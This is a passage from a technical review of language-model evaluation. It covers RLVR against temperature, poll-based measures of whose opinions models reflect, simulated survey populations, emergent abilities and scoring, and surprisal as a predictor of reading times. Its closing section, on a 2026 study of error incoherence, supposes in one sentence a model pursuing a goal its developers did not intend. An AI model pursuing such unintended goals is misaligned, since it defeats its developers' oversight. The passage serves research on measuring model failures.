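In these experiments, RLVR improved first-attempt accuracy more than lowering the temperature did. On all 120 AIME problems, the Qwen3-4B base model solved 11.7% with greedy decoding, against 19.3% for the RLVR model. In Karan and Du's experiment, RLVR beat T = 0.25 by 9.5 points on MATH-500. Some of these gains may come from better formatting.

RLVR narrowed the range of solvable problems in some models, but it does not always do so. Yue and colleagues still found narrowing under the matched-entropy control in the pair they tested, but they found little or none after short training. In one of the model pairs that Wen and colleagues tested, RLVR improved programming results even at k = 1,024.

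No single temperature setting could produce the changes seen in the RLVR models for which there is direct evidence. It is still unclear whether RLVR mostly sharpens the distribution over whole replies. The previous section's log-ratio test on complete replies could settle this without relying on a power sampler, which may not reach its target distribution.

No experiment here shows that RLVR lets a model solve problems it previously could not. If a base model fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A better test would track how the success rate on such problems changes during training, using new problems and several training runs. The base and trained models would get equal numbers of attempts and prompts that produce readable answers, with each model's temperature tuned on problems outside the test. The test would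 also measure answer entropy, and mathematicians would grade the reasoning without knowing which model wrote it.

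## Whether survey answers show whose opinions a model holds

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of real people to learn whose views it expresses. The result depends heavily on how spread out the answers are. A model can seem close to any divided group because it answers almost at random, or far from a group whose majority view it shares because its answers are concentrated.

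### Asking a model poll questions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they took the probability the model gave each answer letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They compared the resulting distribution with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

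Their score uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how many places along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with N options,

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always gives the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores zero.

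On average across the questions, all 60 groups were closer to the US public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The base models came closest to moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback came closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and more education. All the models matched older and widowed people poorly.

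| Group | ada (base, 350 million parameters) | davinci (base, 175 billion) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF, 175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Of the nine models, the smallest, ada, scored highest for every income and ideological group. It would be surprising if a model that small captured American opinion best.

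The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested whether its answers matched the majority view of some group. They sharpened the human answers with a temperature of 0.001, which turns a 60/40 split into 100/0. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

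### A group that splits 60 to 40

An invented example shows how spread affects these scores. 60% of people in one group answer "yes" to a question, and 85% of people in another group do. With two answer options, a model's score is 1 minus the difference between its share of "yes" answers and the group's.

| Model's "yes" share | Score with the 60% group | Score with the 85% group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
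| 90% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 35% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A model that has no information about the question and answers 50/50 gets the best score with the first group. The model that answers 90/10 has the right majority but scores lowest, below even the model that has the majority wrong. Raising its temperature to 5.4 would change its answers to 60/40 and raise its score to 1.00.

Sharpening can also change which group a model seems to represent. If a base model answers 60/40, it matches the first group exactly and scores 0.75 with the second. Post-training that acted like a temperature of 0.18 would move its answers to 90/10 and make the second group the better match. An evaluator could then report that post-training had shifted the model's opinions from the first group's to the second's, even though its preferred answer had stayed the same.

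### Census questions and the letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) applied the same method to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million respondents. To compare questions with different numbers of options, they divided each entropy by its maximum, so 1 means an even spread over the options.

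The entropy of people's answers depends on the question. Answers about the respondent's sex are split almost evenly, whereas nearly everyone answers "no" when asked about giving birth in the past year. The entropy of the base models' answers hardly varied between questions but differed greatly between models, rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. An evaluator could easily have mistaken this rise for evidence that larger models represent a more varied population.

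The actual cause was a preference for the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the options in different orders and measured the bias as the average probability of "A" minus the probability expected by chance. A model that gives "A" 90% of its probability on every two-option question, whatever the options say, has a bias of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.47 bits on each question. All the models had a substantial bias. It was particularly strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and this lowered their entropy. Instruction tuning did not weaken the bias. It persisted when "A" was not the first label in the list, so it differs from the human tendency to choose early options.

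Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. They used up to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models. After this adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question and at every size, and the trend with size disappeared.

Averaging over both answer orders removes the bias towards a letter but can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model prefers "yes" to "no" by 60 to 40 and "A" to "B" by 90 to 10, and the odds multiply. It answers "yes" 93% of the time when "yes" is option A and 14% when it is option B. The average is 54%, so most of the preference disappears. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 60%. Larger base models had a weaker bias and their adjusted answers were still nearly even, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole result.

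Answers spread evenly across the options are also reasonable for a census questionnaire, because a language model has no sex or health insurance to report. The census results alone therefore don't show that models lack opinions.

### Agreement as a measure of the group

If a model spreads its answers evenly, its distance from a group depends only on the group. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence,

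KL(group ‖ even answers) = log₂ N − H(group)

where H is the entropy of the group's answers. The distance is 0.03 bits for a group that splits 60/40 and 0.53 bits for one that splits 90/10. It is also 0.03 bits for a group that splits 40/60, so the model seems equally close to two groups with opposite majorities.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that each model appeared closest to the US states whose census answers had the highest entropy. They found the same relation in the Pew polls and in about 2,300 questions from international opinion surveys. Within their demographic categories, moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly spread answers in the Pew polls, while people aged 65 and over and widowed people gave the least evenly spread. These differences in entropy explain most of what Santurkar and colleagues reported about base models, without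 assuming that the models hold anyone's opinions.

Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they reordered the options. This check could not reveal the problem, because agreement is related to group entropy both before and after averaging over orders.

The explanation is less complete for instruction-tuned and very large models. After adjustment, the entropy of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, so the question's content influenced their answers more. But their entropy was still usually higher than the census respondents', and instruction tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but on 19 of the 25 questions it was still nearer to an even spread. Before averaging over orders, three large models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct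 models) did not show the link between agreement and group entropy on the Pew polls. All 43 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current, far more capable models may depart from the pattern more often.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after RLHF could also come from order and label biases. The comparison with sharpened human answers is some evidence against this. Sharpening removes nearly all the spread from a group's answers, and text-davinci-003's answers also had little spread, so its match with liberals and moderates must come mainly from which options it chose. This is evidence that one model had a political lean on contentious topics. The comparison doesn't show how well the model reflects the size of a majority, because sharpening removes that information.

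### Simulated populations

Some researchers use a model to stand in for a population of respondents, so its answers must differ between simulated people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested two common ways to produce such differences. They either raised the temperature or began each prompt with a description of a different person. As controls, they began some prompts with unrelated text or scrambled words.

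In one task, Murthy and colleagues asked each of 150 simulated participants twice to name a colour they associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Two answers from the same person are usually more alike than answers from different people. The score measured how much further apart the colours were between participants than within the same participant. Humans scored 15.8, and none of the models, which all had seven billion parameters, scored that high. Changing the prompt raised the score more than changing the temperature did, but prompts with unrelated or scrambled text raised it more than prompts describing people.

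Preference-trained models generally scored lower than matched models without that training, consistent with the losses of diversity described earlier. The exception was a pair of Gemma models when the researchers varied the temperature.

The published formula for this measure averages the absolute gap over participants, so it also counts random variation. Identical people who each chose at random between two colours 40 units apart would score 14, nearly as much as real people. This makes the models' low scores more striking, but a small increase in the score from a higher temperature or scrambled text may be noise rather than simulated individuality.

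The second task was to judge which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. People differ more in how they understand politicians than animals. The estimated probability that a human population holds more than one concept of a word was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Most models had lower estimates for both categories and did not show the difference between them. Raising the temperature slightly lowered the estimates.

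Temperature also had little effect in a larger test by Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (*Expressing Social Emotions*, 2026). They asked six models to rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly a European American, Mexican or Chilean person would express various emotions in everyday situations. They sampled each prompt 190 times and converted the entropy of the ratings into an effective number of categories, which is 1 if every rating is the same and 6 if all six are equally common. For European Americans, the models averaged 2.8 effective categories and human participants averaged 4.9.

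The researchers then raised each model's temperature to the highest value that still gave coherent answers. Only Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek R1 gave significantly more varied ratings. The other models' output distributions may have been so concentrated that an ordinary increase in temperature made little difference, as happened with text-davinci-002 at a temperature of 1.4.

More variety did not make the answers more accurate. Qwen's ratings changed the most, and they moved further from the human results. At the default temperature it correctly rated Latin Americans as more expressive overall than European Americans, but at the higher temperature it rated European Americans as more expressive. In the human study, European Americans expressed emotions that assert individuality, such as pride, more than those that strengthen relationships, such as friendliness. All six models gave the opposite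 result at both temperatures.

### Variation between people and within one person

A simulated population can give varied answers overall even if each simulated person always answers the same way. The entropy of the pooled answers has two parts:

H(pooled) = average H(one person's answers) + I(person; answer)

The last term, mutual information, is the number of bits you learn about the answer from knowing who gave it. In each of three invented populations of 100 people, 60% of all answers are "yes", and the pooled entropy is the same.

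| Population | Pooled entropy (bits) | Average within a person | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 always say "yes", 40 always say "no" | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |
| All say "yes" 60% of the time | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| 50 say "yes" 90% of the time, 50 say it 30% of the time | 0.971 | 0.675 | 0.296 |

Greedy decoding would leave the first population at 60% "yes", move the second to 100% and the third to 50%. Comparing pooled answers at a single temperature cannot distinguish these populations.

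Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured both parts in *Answering the persona, not the person*, using variance instead of entropy. They created a persona for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about the respondent, such as age, country and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The table gives each variance as a share of the total variance in the real respondents' answers.

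| | Real respondents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable from the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

Gemini's answers have almost as much total variance as real people's, but most of it comes from differences between personas, whereas most human variance comes from differences between people who would have similar personas. Simulated answers don't always vary too little. On trust in other people, Gemini's personas produced 1.2 times the total variance among real respondents.

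Repeated sampling did not supply the missing variation. When Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times as each of 1,000 personas, the variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that personas leave unexplained. Gemini's answers varied more than GPT-5-mini's even though Gemini ran at T = 0 and GPT-5-mini ran at its fixed default of 1, so temperature does not explain the difference between the models. The two models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the individual people on whom the personas were based.

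A small experiment shows how such a population can pass a check on its averages. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma as 16 personas. In three of four conditions, average cooperation in the first round fell within a range based on human studies, and in the fourth it missed the range by 0.011. In one of the conditions that passed, the eight personas with mostly cooperative traits cooperated 76% of the time and the other eight 9% of the time.

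Nakajima estimates that differences between personas account for 47% to 96% of the variation, depending on the statistical assumptions. The assumptions matter this much because each persona played only six games per condition. The prompt's wording also affected the answers. Without a persona, rewriting and moving one sentence about whether the game would continue raised cooperation from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40.

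### Separating the order of opinions from their spread

Newer studies score the direction of a model's answers separately from their spread. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested which emotions or groups received higher ratings, then measured spread by counting effective categories. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts in security surveys and measured relative similarity separately from absolute error. The models reproduced the overall shape of the experts' answers but gave rare options too much probability.

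Suchecki and Florès also measured how far each model's average answer was from the human average. On interest in politics, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested". The most common human answer was "hardly interested", which 35% of people chose, while 33% chose "quite interested". Sharpening the pooled human answers would have made "hardly interested" more common, so the models must differ from the public in more than the spread of their answers.

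Another way to avoid sampling is to ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each answer. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models describe the distribution of a group's answers better than they simulate it. Such a description can show what a model has learned about a group, but not whether the model's own answers resemble the group's.

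To test whether a model's default answers resemble one group's more than another's, an evaluator could select questions on which the two groups have opposite majorities of the same size, such as 60/40 and 40/60, so that both groups' answers have the same entropy. The model's answers are closer to those of the group that shares its majority answer, and changing the temperature cannot reverse this when the answers are single tokens. The evaluator would average the log-odds over all orders of the options, repeat the test with reworded questions, and count how often the model matches each group's majority. A model without relevant opinions should match each about half the time.

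To test whether the model also gets the sizes of the majorities right, an evaluator needs a wider set of questions. The evaluator could fit one temperature for each group on half of the questions, then use the other half to score both the model and a baseline that always splits its answers evenly. In the invented example, the fitted temperature raises the 90/10 model's score with the first group from 0.70 to 1.00, while the 50/50 model stays at 0.90 because no temperature changes an even split. If a model still scores no better than the baseline, the test has not shown that it represents the group.

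Simulated populations should be compared with stronger baselines. In *Synthetic social data* (2025), a random sample of two people was more reliable than the models' answers in most cases. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites a result in which a Gaussian copula matched the best simulated respondents. A Gaussian copula is a statistical model of how answers vary together, and it doesn't use a language model.

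A simulated population should also reproduce both kinds of variation, but an evaluator could fake the missing variation by adding random noise to each answer. Real people's unexplained differences are partly consistent across questions. For example, someone who trusts strangers more than their age, country and values predict may also think people are fairer than those facts predict. The test must therefore check whether answers to different questions remain correlated after accounting for the persona. Suchecki and Florès sent every question in a separate request with no memory of earlier answers, so only the persona could link one simulated person's answers. To simulate individuals, a model would need either its earlier answers or more facts about each person.

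## Two findings about model size: sudden abilities and human reading times

Two well-known trends with model size looked different once researchers examined the models' probabilities or scored their answers less strictly. The first is that larger models seemed to gain abilities suddenly, but much of the suddenness came from the scoring. The second is that larger models were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Raising the temperature improved every model's predictions, but the smaller models still predicted better than the larger ones.

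### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In a typical case, models of several sizes score no better than chance, and a larger one scores far above it. On a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. On a test of word meanings in context, GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and only Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, did better. The paper concludes that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, a dangerous ability could also appear without warning.

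Many of these tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and a model gives the right token the same probability at each position. If that probability is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, an answer sampled at T = 1 is right 3%, 17% or 59% of the time, respectively. The table adds a weaker model and two other decoding settings, and assumes that one wrong token has all the remaining probability at each position.

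| Probability of the right token | Average wrong tokens at T = 1 | Success at T = 1 | Success at T = 0.5 | Success under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | 3% | Tie |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% | 43% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% | 94% | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one per row, while the success rate starts near zero and then climbs quickly. A lower temperature makes the climb steeper, and greedy decoding turns it into a single jump.

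Where that jump occurs depends on how the model spreads its probability over wrong tokens. If the tokens are digits and the nine wrong digits are equally likely, greedy decoding gets the answer right as soon as the right digit's probability passes 0.1. At that probability, a sampled answer would be right only about once in 100,000 attempts.

Small tests can also hide early progress. On a 100-question test with one sample per question, the weakest model in the table would score zero 78% of the time.

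### Scoring the same outputs differently

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of score had created many of the published jumps. They start from the observation that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters grows. With natural logarithms, the probability of the right token is exp(−loss), so the success rate on an answer of L tokens is roughly

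success ≈ exp(−L × loss)

Suppose each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of getting every token of a five-token answer right then rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The formula assumes that errors at different positions are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones.

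They tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact answers, the ability appeared suddenly for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers.

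Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these jumps involved two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use these scores. Stronger evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when measured with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

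The researchers also created a jump in image classifiers by counting a success only when a network classified several images correctly in a row. They argued that the choice of score can explain some reported jumps, but did not claim that real jumps never happen.

### Smooth improvement without new knowledge

Wei and colleagues had already looked at models' probabilities on six BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss fell across model sizes at which the usual scores stayed near chance. On multiple-choice tasks, a change in how spread out the probabilities are can produce the same result, so the falling loss may not mean that the smaller models were making progress the scores missed.

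Suppose a model performs at chance on a set of two-option questions, but always gives one option a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is 2.20 bits. A larger model that also performs at chance, but gives each option a probability of 0.5, has a loss of 1 bit. The Brier score, where lower is better, also improves, from 0.905 to 0.5. Both scores improve smoothly if models become less overconfident as they grow, even if none of them learns anything about the task.

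On the three multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together as model size increased. They attribute this to larger models giving fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1. The two averages separated only beyond a certain size, at which point accuracy rose substantially.

An evaluator can remove this effect by fitting a temperature to each model on separate questions before computing the loss. In the invented example, the best temperature for the overconfident model is infinite, which lowers its loss to 1 bit and removes the apparent progress.

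The other three tasks required the model to write an answer. On these, Wei and colleagues found a bend in the loss curve at about the model size where the usual score began to improve. They still saw jumps when they used scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlap with a reference answer. However, Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU and one version of ROUGE drop sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, so these scores are a poor test of whether a jump is real.

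### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice results are hard to predict even with a smoother score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. They went through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into its accuracy, and checked at each step how closely the result for each question tracked training compute.

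The evaluator first takes the probability of the right answer among everything the model could write, then rescales the probabilities of the listed options to sum to 1. The model is marked correct if the right option has the highest probability. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the probability before rescaling had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, the share fell to about 40%. It was similar for the Brier score and lower for accuracy.

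Rescaling makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change with model size differently from that of the right option. Suppose the right option out of four has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the whole remaining 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models tend to give more probability to both right and wrong options, but that the probabilities of the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

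These fluctuations do not average out over a test, so a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Matching the models' entropies would not help, because changing the temperature never alters which one-token option is most likely.

### Evidence for real jumps

Some researchers still find thresholds after changing the score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during pretraining. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved steadily as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

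For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and found the same threshold. The Brier score started improving earlier but improved faster once loss fell below the threshold, though they warn that a better Brier score does not always mean a better model. Their curves bend at the threshold and then climb gradually, which supports a delayed start to learning more than a sudden leap. Models of different sizes performed alike when they had the same loss, so the threshold concerns how well a model predicts text, which depends on the amount of training as well as on size.

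The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises two objections to the 2023 critique. It lists tasks such as modular arithmetic on which jumps remain under continuous scores, citing Wei and colleagues, though their partial-credit scores included BLEU and ROUGE. Its other objection is more convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps with a formula that divides the range of a model family's scores by a typical step between neighbouring sizes:

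(highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps)

The formula gives 85/10, or 8.5, for four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. This is below the threshold for a jump even though scores rise from 20% to 90% between the last two models, so the formula can miss the pattern it is meant to detect.

Random variation between training runs may also explain some jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial values, among other things. On an addition task that required generalising to a different length, the runs fell into separate clusters of better and worse performance. The clusters remained when performance was measured with a continuous score, the loss on the token in the answer that the model predicted worst. For example, if a model gives four correct tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the fifth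 0.1, its average loss is 0.68 bits and its worst-token loss is 3.3 bits.

This can produce a jump even when the underlying trend is gradual. Suppose the chance that a model learns to add during training rises steadily with model size, from 10% to 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size could easily see several failures followed by a success. Training many models of each size would reveal the gradual rise, even though each model either learns to add or doesn't.

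*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. This is evidence of a real reorganisation inside the model. But these two measures describe the text the model writes, so an abrupt change in them need not mean that the model has gained an ability.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from a model that writes four digits out of five correctly. For that user, success arrives quickly as models grow, even if another score rises smoothly. A forecaster can use the smoother score as an early warning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

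### Surprisal and reading times

The second trend concerns how well language models predict human reading. The surprisal of a word is

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding text)

A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.001 has about 10 bits. If a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals. People tend to spend longer on less predictable words, so psychologists of language use surprisal to predict reading times.

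To test a language model, researchers first predict reading times from simpler facts, such as each word's length. They then add the model's surprisal as a predictor and measure how much more probable the observed reading times become. For years, models that predicted text better also did better on this test.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, and found the reverse. In every family, the smallest model predicted human reading times best, and the fit got worse with each increase in size. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and the other came from the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials.

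The larger models predicted names, other nouns and adjectives too well to match human reading times. After "Elvis", for example, a large model can easily predict "Presley", whereas people tend to slow down at names. On groups of words like these, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest model than in the smallest, and the predicted reading times were too short.

The fall in surprisal was uneven across words. The statistical model compensated by multiplying every value by a larger number, which made the predicted reading times too long for words such as conjunctions, whose surprisal had changed less. A uniform fall would not have worsened the predictions, because the larger multiplier would have offset it. Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorise rare word sequences that human readers have not seen often enough to expect.

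### Raising the temperature

If larger models are more confident than people, a higher temperature might correct their predictions. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, tested this on the four sizes of GPT-2, from Small to XL, using three sets of English reading times. They tried temperatures from 1 to 10, and the best were all between 2.5 and 3.25. The gains in the table are the increases in surprisal's contribution at each model's best temperature.

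| Reading data | Gain for GPT-2 Small | Gain for GPT-2 XL | Rise in XL's contribution relative to Small's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee (newspaper editorials) | 23% | 43% | 17% |
| Natural Stories | 60% | 89% | 18% |
| Brown (mixed texts) | 14% | 24% | 9% |

The last column is XL's improvement divided by Small's. For example, if XL's surprisal had originally contributed 70% as much as Small's on Natural Stories, it would contribute 83% as much after both models were adjusted. Temperature scaling improved every model's fit and narrowed the gap between sizes, but Liu and colleagues found that smaller models still predicted reading times best.

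Poor calibration could not explain the trend either. XL had the lowest calibration error of the four models on all three sets of texts. This error was measured on next-token predictions and is different from the entropy calibration of generated text described earlier. The temperature that best fit human reading times also made calibration much worse. For example, it raised GPT-2 Small's error on the newspaper editorials from 1.4% to 28.7%. A model can therefore give accurate probabilities for the next word without matching human readers' expectations.

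#### Why a higher temperature helps

For a word that is a single token, the surprisal at temperature T is

surprisal at T = surprisal / T + log₂ Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The statistical model of reading times can undo the division by T, so the only new information is in the second term. This term is larger when the model's probability is more spread out.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two distributions, (0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0). The first word has a surprisal of 0.32 bits in both, but at T = 2 this rises to 1 bit in the first distribution and only 0.58 bits in the second. Part of the better fit might therefore come from added information about the model's uncertainty at each word, not just from correcting its confidence.

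However, most of the improvement came from words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. A higher temperature usually raises the surprisal of each token, and these increases add up over the tokens in a word. Suppose one word consists of two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, and another is a single token with a probability of 0.81. Both words have a surprisal of 0.30 bits. If the remaining probability at each position is spread evenly over 10,000 other tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the surprisal to 10.2 bits for the two-token word and 5.6 bits for the one-token word.

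Words that GPT-2 splits tend to be rare or long, and many are names. The larger models underestimate the reading times of these words, so the extra surprisal happens to help. Names gained the most, and grammatical words such as conjunctions gained the least.

Liu and colleagues think the improvement may be largely a side effect of how the model splits words into tokens. They propose retraining GPT-2 with a vocabulary that contains every word in the reading data as a single token. If a higher temperature no longer helped that model, the original explanation about human uncertainty would lose most of its support. They also suggest that people may look at the split words several times, which would lengthen the reading times.

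### Rival explanations and Chinese readers

Other explanations concern what larger models learn. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. Larger models may learn associations for rare words that people do not know. They may also rely less on simple statistics about which words commonly follow each other, which human readers seem sensitive to. Oh and Schuler found that names and grammatical words contribute in opposite directions. Data leakage, where the texts people read also appear in a model's training data, does not seem to be the cause, because the trend persisted in models trained on carefully filtered text.

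Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the trend holds in Chinese. They trained five models from scratch on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with three sets of eye-tracking data. Two earlier studies had found that surprisal did not reliably predict Chinese reading times, but in this study it helped predict them in every case. They attribute the difference to their larger datasets and to models trained on Chinese. The table shows how much surprisal contributed to predicting total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

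| Reading material | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models predicted reading times better for the novel, medium-sized ones did best for the news, and the largest did much worse than the rest for the encyclopedia-style passages. The same models were used for every type of text, so model size alone cannot determine whether the predictions get better or worse.

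The amount of training mattered too. On the news reports, the largest model predicted total reading time best after about 2.5 billion training tokens. By the end of training, its surprisal contributed 24% less to the prediction.

To test the explanation based on simple statistics, Zhu and colleagues measured how closely each model's surprisal followed that of a trigram model, which predicts a token from only the two before it. For the news reports and the encyclopedia-style passages, both this similarity and the quality of the reading-time predictions fell later in training. For the novel, the largest model's similarity fell as much as it did for the news, but its contribution to predicting reading times fell only 3% from its peak. Moving away from simple statistics is therefore not enough to make a model worse at predicting reading times. The type of text may matter, but the study included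 only one novel, so it cannot separate the effect of text type from other differences between the datasets.

### What the two corrections left unexplained

Scoring partial progress explained the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic without changing the models or their outputs. It did not explain why some test scores stay at chance until a model's loss reaches a threshold, or why models that differ only in their random seed can end up with different abilities. The correction for reading times did change the models' probabilities, but the smaller models still predicted reading times better. It improved the predictions mainly for words split into several tokens, so even the part of the trend it removed may have little to do with overconfidence.

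A stricter test of the reading-time trend would use only words that are a single token in every model. The evaluator would fit a temperature to each model on half of the readers' data, add the model's uncertainty at each word as a separate predictor, and compare the models on the other half. If the smaller models then lost their advantage, differences in spread would be a good explanation for it. If they kept it, the cause would more likely be which words the larger models have learned to expect. It would be worth running the test on several kinds of text because, as in the Chinese results, the direction of the trend can change from one to another.

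## Whether larger models fail less consistently

Two models can be wrong equally often, yet one may repeat the same mistake on every attempt while the other makes varied mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how this changes with model size, because a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend should fail consistently. On the hardest questions, the share of errors that came from inconsistent mistakes was often as large in large models as in small ones, or larger. However, that share depends on accuracy as well as on how much the answers vary, so it can rise even when a model changes its answer less often.

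### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a predictor's error into bias, the error of its average prediction, and variance, the scatter of individual predictions around that average. They usually consider what would happen if they trained the predictor many times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and sample many answers to each question. They call the part of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

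error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means that the model's errors are all systematic, and a value of 1 means that none are.

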